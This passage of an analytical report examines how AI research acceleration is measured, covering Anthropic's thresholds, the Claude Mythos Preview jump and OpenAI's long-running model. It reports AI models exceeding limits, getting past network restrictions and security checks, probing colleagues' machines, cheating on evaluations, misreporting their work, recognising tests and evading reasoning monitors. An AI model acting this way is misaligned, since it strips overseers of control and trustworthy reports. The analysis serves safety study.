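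The 8x, 81x and 1,000x figures describe nearly the same acceleration, although the largest is over a hundred times the smallest. Davidson's 8x leaves out chips and assumes that algorithms normally improve twofold a year. The 81x figure includes chips and assumes a threefold gain from algorithms. The 1,000x figure also includes post-training and assumes faster growth in chips. Anthropic kept the same doubling in 2026, though the change from 81x to 1,000x could make its threshold look about 12 times stricter.

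Davidson's proposal is somewhat stricter than Anthropic's at the danger line. He assumes that software supplies only a third of normal progress, so tripling the pace of software progress makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would require software to progress four times as fast. His proposal is much stricter at the warning sign, where he would already have a developer pause.

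Whether a thousandfold rise in a year is a danger sign therefore depends on the estimate of the usual pace. It is twice the usual pace only if that estimate is about 32x a year.

### Productive researchers and faster progress

Doubling researchers' productivity increases the pace of progress by much less than a factor of two. In the 9x example, if software improves at twice its normal speed, it gains 9x instead of 3x. Compute still grows threefold, so the total is 27x, which is one and a half times the usual pace.

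Software progress might not double either. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast but doesn't shorten the waiting, the same work takes 55% as long, so the researcher gets 1.8 times as much done. If many researchers speed up at once, they may also compete for the same chips.

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that the difference between productivity and progress is large. METR, the evaluation organisation, spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining the company's data and interviewing its employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Over the preceding year, however, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen only 1.9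 times as fast as before. The 12x comes from informal polls and interviews, and people may well overestimate how much a tool helps them. It also describes users of the newest model, whereas the 1.9x covers a whole year. Anthropic would still have met a threshold based on reported productivity much earlier than one based on progress, even with generous allowances for these problems.

### Speed, step size and ability

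The main weakness of a threshold on speed is the delay in measuring speed, which Stein-Perlman had already criticised in the thousandfold version. Anthropic described the same problem in the papers it filed with US regulators before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company warned in October 2026 that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and added a week later that this had happened before.

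On 10 November Anthropic announced in another filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" allows this, and relying on expectations is a sensible way to deal with evidence that arrives late. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and the company had METR withhold the forecasts that METR had seen.

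Observed speed is also hard to estimate precisely near the threshold. In August Anthropic had estimated its acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private version of the company's report that progress had become 1.97 times as fast, though Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. The estimate of 1.9 for the year to October has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Such data can't show whether the true figure is above or below two, so a rule that requires nothing at 1.9 and a great deal at 2.0 needs more precision than the measurements have.

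Outsiders have even less evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one step up. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models' scores are included. This supports Davidson's fear that rivals and governments won't be able to see software progress as they can see chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the public an outside judgement, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

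A threshold on step size can catch a sudden leap that a threshold on speed could miss while the developer waits for 18 months of data. The developer decides how much compute goes into a training run, so it can limit that part of the step in advance. It can also test a finished model before using it, even if the model is far better than expected. But a limit on step size alone would allow any number of small steps in quick succession, as long as the developer tested each one, and laws or vaccines would still fall behind.

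Anthropic's 2024 policy had both kinds of rule, but the 2026 policy has no equivalent of the old fourfold limit between assessments. It requires a risk report every three to six months, and a further analysis if the company releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. At 81x a year, effective compute grows threefold in three months and ninefold in six. For a model used only inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks, and the model may be doing research throughout that time.

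Tests of ability avoid some of the problems with both speed and step size, because a developer can run them on a single new model without knowing its effective compute or waiting for a trend. Two such tests, Davidson's ten research tasks and Anthropic's question of whether models could replace its research staff, differ greatly in difficulty. In November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing all its researchers. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold through acceleration. According to METR, people still directed the work and used AI mainly as an assistant.

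AI can evidently speed up research a great deal before it can do the whole job, so a test for complete replacement is too demanding to serve as an early warning. A model would pass Davidson's test much earlier, though perhaps so early that a company under competitive pressure would be tempted to explain the result away. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

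## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump measured in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that scored well above the company's earlier trend. By Anthropic's measurement, its models had recently been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before. Even so, the company concluded that its threshold for AI research, which required AI to double the pace of progress, had not been met.

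### How Anthropic fitted the trend

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model introduces the Anthropic ECI (AECI), the company's own version of Epoch AI's single-score index. Anthropic calculated it from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks appear in both sets of data, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ones.

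Anthropic plotted its own models' scores against time, keeping only those that had set a new company record. It then fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier. It tried each of the last three models before Mythos Preview as the point where the line breaks. These two breaks gave the lowest and highest ratios:

| Line broken at | Earlier pace | Later pace | Ratio |
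|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.28 |

The highest ratio is also the one based on the least data. It comes from a line that starts at Opus 4.6, the last model before Mythos Preview, so it rests on little more than those two models. It is also sensitive to their announcement dates, which were only two months apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later, the final stretch of the line would have been half as steep.

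The score is also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy to show how far Mythos Preview exceeded their level. Anthropic estimated the error by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and it describes the error bars as quite large. They don't account for the possibility that the benchmarks as a whole favour skills Mythos Preview happens to have, and Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. The bend in the trend remained after changes to the data and method, but its size varied a lot.

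### Eight months of progress in two

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from the highest ratio, since two months at 4.28 times the old pace is 8.6 months of progress. It also gives scores read off Anthropic's chart, which rose from about 153 to about 161, only six months' worth. At 67.4 points a year, the rise over two months would have been 11 points, and the author suspects the chart reading is the source of the mismatch. Anthropic's report on its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, allows a third estimate. It places Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line rising at 13.6 points a year, which is about five months ahead of schedule, or seven months of progress in two.

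Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, concluded that the model was not far off trend. The writer Ramez Naam also got a less impressive result when he converted the scores to the public scale, but he used a Claude model for the conversion, and Forecasting AI Futures noticed that at least one score on his chart didn't match the published one. Marcus's view is easier to defend over a long period than a short one, because a five-month lead is small beside several years of steady progress but large for something that appeared within two months. AI Impacts counts only discontinuities of ten years or more, and this one was about half a year at most.

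Anthropic has not published a figure for the model's training compute, so nobody outside the company can say by what factor effective compute rose. Outsiders can only estimate what rise would normally bring that much progress. Six months at 9x a year is 3x, and 8.6 months at 35x a year is about 13x, both far below a thousandfold. But this calculation assumes the usual relation between compute and capability, which might not hold for an unusual model.

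Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that much of the jump came from larger or better pretraining. Forecasting AI Futures mentions leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new class of models larger than the Opus series. If size was the main cause, the jump may have been a one-time gain, after which progress returns to its old pace from a higher level.

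Later models give mixed evidence on this. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend line. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, found that the model didn't advance the frontier either. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, making it the first Opus model to reach the higher line. So the jump was more than one oddly high score, but these models don't show that the faster pace continued.

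### Was AI the cause?

Anthropic's threshold is meant to detect a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so the company had to ask what caused the bend. It gives four reasons for thinking AI had not doubled the pace.

The most direct evidence comes from interviews in which the people responsible for the advances Anthropic could identify said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic keeps the advances secret, though it gave external reviewers some further detail. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, recalls a trial in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. But those programmers overestimated AI's help, so staff who remember getting little may well be right.

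Anthropic also argues that the bend can't show how much Mythos Preview will speed up work on its successors, because any AI that helped to build Mythos Preview was an earlier model. This is true, but it isn't reassuring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause a larger one.

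The third reason is that progress doesn't speed up in proportion to staff productivity. Anthropic's technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average. Anthropic estimated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40x.

Redwood Research agrees with the principle but gets a very different number. Its rough model is

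overall speed-up = ⅔ × X^0.55 + ⅓

Here X is how many times faster the staff work at everything, including meetings and thinking. Two-thirds of progress comes from better algorithms and a third from larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. The exponent is below one because experiments also need compute. If X is 4, progress is about 1.75 times as fast, and X needs to be only 5.3 for progress to be twice as fast. Redwood Research considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, so the table shows the results for exponents in that range.

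| Exponent on staff speed | Overall speed-up if staff are 4x as fast | Staff speed-up needed for a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.1x | 3.7x |

Even the lowest exponent puts the doubling at about half of Anthropic's 40x, and the highest would mean that staff who really were four times as fast had already passed it. Redwood Research doubts that they were. It guesses that AI helped about as much as having staff work 1.55 times as fast, which would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. The 4x came from an informal Slack poll, and Anthropic later warned that quick answers to such a question were unlikely to be reliable. Anthropic was therefore probably right that it had not reached a doubling in April, but it had little basis for thinking that a doubling was so far away.

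Anthropic reports that when it investigated early claims of major discoveries by Mythos Preview, the model's contributions turned out to be smaller than first claimed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up only positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody mentioned. Many small time savings could also speed up research without a major discovery.

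The company's main reason for its decision, however, was its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgment that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially the senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. In an outside test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that this would take an experienced engineer between several days and a week. But the model also judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. Anthropic was less confident in its decision than it had been for any earlier model.

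### A moderate gain overall and a sudden one in hacking

The gain was very uneven across skills. The table compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, the previous frontier model, on five kinds of task.

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.79 and 0.91 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 66% | 77% |
| Reproducing known software flaws | 67% | 83% |
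| Full success in a browser-security test | under 1% | 72% |
| Simulated 32-step network attack | 16 steps on average | finished 3 of 10 attempts |

The virology scores barely changed, partly because they were already high, while the browser score rose from almost nothing to nearly three-quarters. In the browser test, the models had to turn crashes in an old version of Firefox into working attacks, without the browser's outer defences in place. Almost every successful run used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws from the test, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models but usually made only partial progress. A large rise in a score can therefore come from a narrow improvement, and this one does not mean that the model could take over a real user's computer.

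The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the simulated network attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but even 7% would be an improvement on the zero completions by earlier models.

As in the earlier example of a 20-step attack, a moderate gain at each step can have this effect. If all 32 steps are equally hard and a single failure ends the attempt, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will finish about 3% of its attempts. To finish 30%, it needs to succeed at each step about 96% of the time. Cutting the failure rate per step by more than half therefore raises the chance of completing the attack about ninefold. An improvement of that order is plausible, since Mythos Preview's failure rate on the separate test of reproducing software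 flaws fell by about half, from 33% to 17%.

The real steps were probably not equally hard. If they were, a model that completed 16 steps on average would succeed at each about 95% of the time and finish roughly a fifth of its attempts, yet no earlier model had finished any. That could be bad luck, since a model with a one-in-five chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about 10% of the time. More likely, the weaker models got stuck at a few difficult steps. In that case, a small gain in the right skill would be enough to take a model from halfway to the end, and neither the overall score nor the average number of steps would help much in predicting it.

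Someone who succeeds 30% of the time and can keep trying has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Attempts on a real network are harder to repeat, because a defender who notices the first one can respond before the second.

### Restricted release and the time it bought

Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, mainly because of its hacking skills. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations that maintain important software use the model for defensive work only. It monitored their use but did not block suspicious requests automatically, because their legitimate work would look much like an attacker's. For later models on general release, it planned to block clearly prohibited requests and most high-risk ones.

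Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require any of this. Its thresholds covered AI research and chemical and biological weapons, and the company restricted the model on separate grounds. So the policy had no threshold for the skill that changed most in practice, and Anthropic's new measure of overall progress could not have identified that skill either.

Anthropic had been using an early version of the model internally since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Before that use began, the company held its first 24-hour alignment review, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview its best-aligned model up to that point, but warns that the same methods could easily be inadequate for significantly more advanced systems.

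Mythos Preview solved every problem Anthropic gave it from a standard set of hacking challenges, so the set could no longer measure how capable it was. The tasks meant to rule out dangerous ability in AI research had the same problem, which had begun with earlier models. Mythos Preview also found two ways to cheat on those tasks that Anthropic had not seen there before, both of which Anthropic's checks detected. One was training a forecasting model on the answers used for grading.

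The restriction gave defenders some time. An intermediate model can also help, as it did with Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found the browser flaws earlier but could almost never exploit them, and Mozilla, Firefox's maker, fixed them in the next version. By the time Anthropic had a model that could exploit them reliably, anyone with an updated browser was safe from those flaws. If Anthropic had gone straight to Mythos Preview, the first model to find the flaws would also have been able to exploit them.

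But the time was short, because by July the public could use Claude Fable 5. Anthropic rated it at least as capable overall as Opus 5, which scored slightly above Mythos Preview overall. Competitors were also close behind. *How scary is Claude Mythos* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of similar results from his company's coding model. A few months may be enough for a large software company to repair its products, but it is much less likely to be enough for the many organisations that run outdated software or reuse passwords. The simulated networks that outside testers used for Mythos Preview had weaknesses of this kind.

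### Following the doubling

Judging whether AI had doubled the pace of progress became harder over the following months. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, which covered Opus 4.6 but not Mythos Preview. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

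According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. The April survey of 18 staff had some of the same weaknesses, though Anthropic gave it less weight.

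In July, Kwa tried to estimate productivity without asking anyone how productive they felt. His conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with them. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day to its software as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so he used a standard economic formula:

U = M^β

M is the increase in code, β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the gain in their total output. If they spent half their time coding, an eightfold increase in code makes U √8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that U stays between about 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can replace other kinds of research work. If code is a poor substitute, for example, researchers will spend less time coding. AI must then have made coding extremely fast for the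 amount of code to rise eightfold, which frees time for other work.

The share of time spent coding matters much more. If it is 30% instead of half, the gain falls from 2.8x to about 1.9x. AI may also use more lines than a person would to do the same thing. Kwa gets 1.8x to 2.1x after allowing for that and for AI helping less with the most important code. His central estimate is about 2.5x, well below the staff's own 4x but above Redwood Research's guess of 1.55x for April.

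Kwa calculates that a 2.8x gain in researchers' output would make research about 1.77 times as fast. He leaves out the third of progress that Redwood Research attributes to larger training runs, and including it lowers the overall speed-up to about 1.5x. That difference is large enough that people who accept the same data on code could disagree about how close a company is to the threshold.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered the period to mid-July and described a "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the model was noticeably better for many internal tasks, though the jump was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Staff were already using it heavily, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered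 improvements in its models.

thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives two measurements of Model 2 that look very different. On the AECI it was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5, about a month of progress. On a test of diagnosing real problems from Anthropic's past research, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. The comparison is a little unfair to Mythos Preview, since Anthropic had removed the problems that it could solve reliably. Still, a model used for research had improved much more at research than its overall score suggested, and this is the skill that would drive a feedback loop.

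The thousandfold figure also reappeared in the August report, as the low end of a range. Anthropic said it was most concerned about self-reinforcing AI research that raises effective compute by between 10³ and 10¹⁰ times within a year. At the old pace of 35x a year, that would be between two and six and a half years of progress in one. Anthropic's 2024 policy had treated a thousandfold rise in a year as roughly a doubling of the pace. The company now treated a doubling as a possible early warning of the rise it was most concerned about.

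According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's figure for the same period was 1.97x, just under double. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1's effect on its research was in line with current trends, and METR's testing supported this. It also found no sustained doubling when it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 later that month.

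When Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, staff using its best internal model were reporting a gain of about 12x. In April, Anthropic had thought a doubling would need 40x. Redwood Research's formula converts a true 12x gain into a threefold speed-up, well above the measured 1.9x, so the formula overshoots if the staff's figure is taken literally. But Redwood correctly warned that the doubling was much closer than Anthropic thought.

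## OpenAI's long-running model: new failures when models work for longer

Anthropic was able to measure the jump to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a case with no such measurement, involving a model that could work on its own for much longer than earlier ones. Safety tests missed problems that came to light during limited use inside the company. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

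OpenAI did not name the model. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a decades-old claim about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model's training compute is not public, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many times more effective compute it used than its predecessors.

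### What went wrong

One failure happened during a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told the long-running model to report its results only on Slack, the company's chat system. When it found a better training method, it instead followed the competition's instructions to submit results publicly, and got past restrictions that should have kept it from reaching outside sites.

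The disclosure did no obvious harm, but OpenAI couldn't undo it. The company quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had already solved the problem it was working on, and tried to get their private solutions. When a security check blocked it, it worked around the check. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to tamper with records, but this model exceeded its authority openly, disclosing what it did in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning. That openness protects people only if someone reads the comments or the reasoning.

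In both cases the model was still pursuing its assigned task but ignored the limits on how it could do so. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so a restriction that a user states at the start may have less effect hours later.

### Why the earlier tests missed it

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying. In the competition, it took an hour to find a way past the restrictions, whereas earlier models gave up on that part of the task.

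Many safeguards also check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. This works less well when a model takes a long series of actions, because each can look acceptable while the whole series leads to something the user would never approve. The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* adds that tests designed for chat assistants, which give brief answers, may not reliably detect the risks of models that pursue a goal for a long time.

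Longer sessions can cause more failures even if a model's tendencies stay the same. For example, a model with a 1% chance of doing something unauthorised in each hour of work is more likely to do so at some point in a longer session.

| Length of session | Chance of at least one unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1% |
| 8 hours | 8% |
| 2 days | 38% |
| 1 week | 82% |

If the hourly risk were constant, a hundred one-hour sessions would reveal about as many failures as one hundred-hour session, so testers could make up for short sessions by running many of them. But OpenAI's model needed an hour to get past the restrictions, so testers could have run thousands of half-hour sessions without seeing it succeed, though they might have noticed it trying. If models also forget their instructions over time, later hours are riskier than early ones.

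Testing long sessions takes a lot of running time. To be 95% confident that fewer than one session in a hundred goes wrong, testers need about 300 sessions in a row without a failure. That takes 300 hours of running time if each session lasts an hour, and nearly six years if each lasts a week. A developer can run the week-long sessions side by side and finish in a week, but they still need 168 times as much running time as the one-hour sessions, and someone has to review the records. Safety testing therefore takes at least as long as the model can work unattended.

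### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI turned the failures it saw into new tests, and found that improving a model's results on them also made the model behave more safely in real use. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single actions and can pause the work and alert the user. It gave users better ways to inspect what the model was doing.

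Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines for no good reason and tried but failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command did no damage because it timed out.

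This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. OpenAI didn't say how many actions the safeguards caught, and it had built them in response to failures like the ones it replayed. OpenAI had also seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, which is a better sign, but that covers only one model in limited use by its own staff.

### How well limited use worked as a test

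OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so developers need to combine testing with limited, monitored use and be able to pause a model when something goes wrong. It defended the same approach in 2025, arguing that progress is continuous. The approach worked in the July episode, since the failures were minor and OpenAI found them before giving more people access. The episode also fits Boaz Barak's expectation that small failures will come before large ones.

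Later results offer some further support. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of its new flagship model, describes a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test measures whether a model exceeds its authorisation when facing a difficult or impossible task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without the public product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI also recorded about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol.

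But the same episode can be read as a warning about small steps. OpenAI's tests were designed for the kind of model it was used to, and they missed important failures in the next kind, even though OpenAI had announced no leap in compute or capability. Old tests may therefore not apply even after a small measured increase. However, OpenAI could have made a large leap without announcing it. If the model used far more compute than its predecessors, the case is closer to an ordinary jump in scale.

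Learning from use also requires that people can recover from the first failure. OpenAI could pause the model, but it couldn't make competitors forget a training method. If the model had published instructions for a weapon, closing the submission quickly would have done little to limit the harm.

New tests can also be too closely tied to the last incident. The UK's AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release in simulated cybersecurity scenarios. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other programs rely on, more often than earlier models did.

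| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went beyond its authorised target (OpenAI) | not given | 48% | 0% |
| Completed an unauthorised simulated attack (AISI) | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The problem had disappeared in OpenAI's test but had become more than four times as common in AISI's. AISI's figure partly reflects skill, since a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it attempts. AISI also ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Even so, the difference between the results is a reason not to treat a perfect score on one test as evidence that a model generally stays within its limits.

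### Later incidents and the shelved Astra

The Hugging Face attack in July was a much more serious containment failure, although the models involved were running without their usual safeguards, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

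OpenAI tightened its training environments after the attack, but on 20 September another research model gained internet access from an environment that was supposed to be offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, warns that AI agents make it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

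OpenAI also used AI agents to look for weaknesses in the services its training environments still relied on, and Business Standard reports that the agents found some in almost every service. In October the company said it had resumed training its most advanced models after a pause, but without internet access. Removing access is more cautious than fixing each weakness as it appears, and it is sensible if the models are finding weaknesses faster than staff can.

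On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back and did not always describe its actions accurately. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not publicly identify.

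Jain described a trade-off that also helps to explain the July case. OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. But a model that keeps going when work is hard may also keep going when it should stop and ask, so OpenAI had to balance persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. This time it found the problem before release, which supports its claim to be learning from experience. But GPT-6.1 was apparently an update to a model that OpenAI had just called its best aligned, and the improvement in alignment did not fully carry over.

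Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

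In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is falling behind on alignment, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. Similar scores could also mean that alignment kept pace with a more capable model. The signs of test recognition make his interpretation more plausible, since a model that behaves well only when it notices a test will score better than its behavior outside tests warrants.

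### Changes in scale and changes in use

A rise in effective compute is a change in scale, but people can also change how they use a model, by letting it run for longer, giving it more tools, running more copies together or checking on it less often. OpenAI changed the model as well as how long it worked, so we can't tell from the July case what longer sessions alone would have done. Still, the failures OpenAI describes are closely linked to persistence and long sessions, and a change in use can evidently make existing safeguards inadequate, much as a change in scale can.

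Thresholds based on effective compute would miss such a change. Running a model for a week instead of an hour uses about 168 times as much inference compute, but none of it counts towards effective compute. Longer sessions would therefore not have triggered even Anthropic's old fourfold rule.

But the two kinds of change are likely to come together. GPT-3 could manage only very short tasks, so users had little reason to let it work unattended for a week. If a thousandfold rise in effective compute let a model do far longer tasks, users would have good reason to give it far more time and access than its predecessor had. A sudden rise in scale could therefore change how models are used just as suddenly, and safeguards would have to catch up with both changes.

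Developers have more control over how a model is used than over what a training run will produce. They could lengthen a model's sessions no more than fourfold at a time and review its behaviour before each extension. Going from one hour to a week would take four such steps. But people want these models because they can finish long jobs without supervision, and every interruption makes them less useful. OpenAI made the first version of its new safeguards deliberately conservative. It has since adjusted them to interrupt less often, and says this has not weakened them.

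## A software-driven intelligence explosion: a thousandfold gain without new chips

OpenAI's long-running model was already doing research that people had assigned to it. If AI systems did most of the research that improves AI, each generation could help build a successor that was better at that research. A software-driven intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems improve AI software without needing more chips. It is the most plausible way for effective compute to rise a thousandfold in about a year. Whether it can happen depends on whether the automated workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.

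### How the loop works

Suppose a developer has a fixed stock of chips and a model that can do everything its human researchers do. The developer runs many copies of the model to research better algorithms, data and training methods. Some of their discoveries reduce the compute needed to run each copy, so the same chips can run more copies. Others reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, so the same chips can train a more capable one. This larger or better workforce then does the next round of research. Hardware improvements take much longer to feed back into research, because they usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

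The first automated workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In a test of AI research skills, models generated an average of about 500,000 tokens per run, with runs lasting up to eight hours. If one run equals a day's work for one researcher, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be about ten times too high or too low. They also assume that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's models.

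They describe the loop with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ ÷ A^β

A is software efficiency, E is research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ shows how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling researchers doubles the growth rate; if it is lower, the growth rate rises by less because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β shows how quickly ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β).

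The returns to research effort, r, equal λ ÷ β and measure how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose r is 1 and nobody duplicates anyone's work. When cumulative research doubles, efficiency doubles, and so does the number of AI researchers. The next doubling of cumulative research requires twice as much work, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes just as long.

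If r is 0.5, the workforce grows to 1.4 times its size while the work doubles, so the next round takes 1.4 times as long and progress slows. If r is 1.5, the workforce grows to 2.8 times its size, and the next round takes 71% as long. AI improves AI in every case, but progress accelerates only when r is above 1.

### How long a thousandfold gain would take

When researchers don't duplicate each other's work, the growth rate of software efficiency (A) rises as A^(1 − 1/r). With r at 1.5, the exponent is one-third, so a thousandfold gain in efficiency makes progress ten times as fast. If AI takes over the research when efficiency is growing 6x a year, the estimate by Ho and colleagues, the first tenfold gain takes about 11 months, the second five months, and the third a little over two. The thousandfold gain takes about 1.5 years in total, compared with almost four at a steady 6x a year.

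| r | Pace after a thousandfold gain | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about a sixth of the starting pace | 10 years |
| 1 | unchanged | 3.9 years |
| 1.2 | 3.2 times | 2.3 years |
| 1.5 | 10 times | 1.5 years |
| 1.9 | 26 times | 1.1 years |

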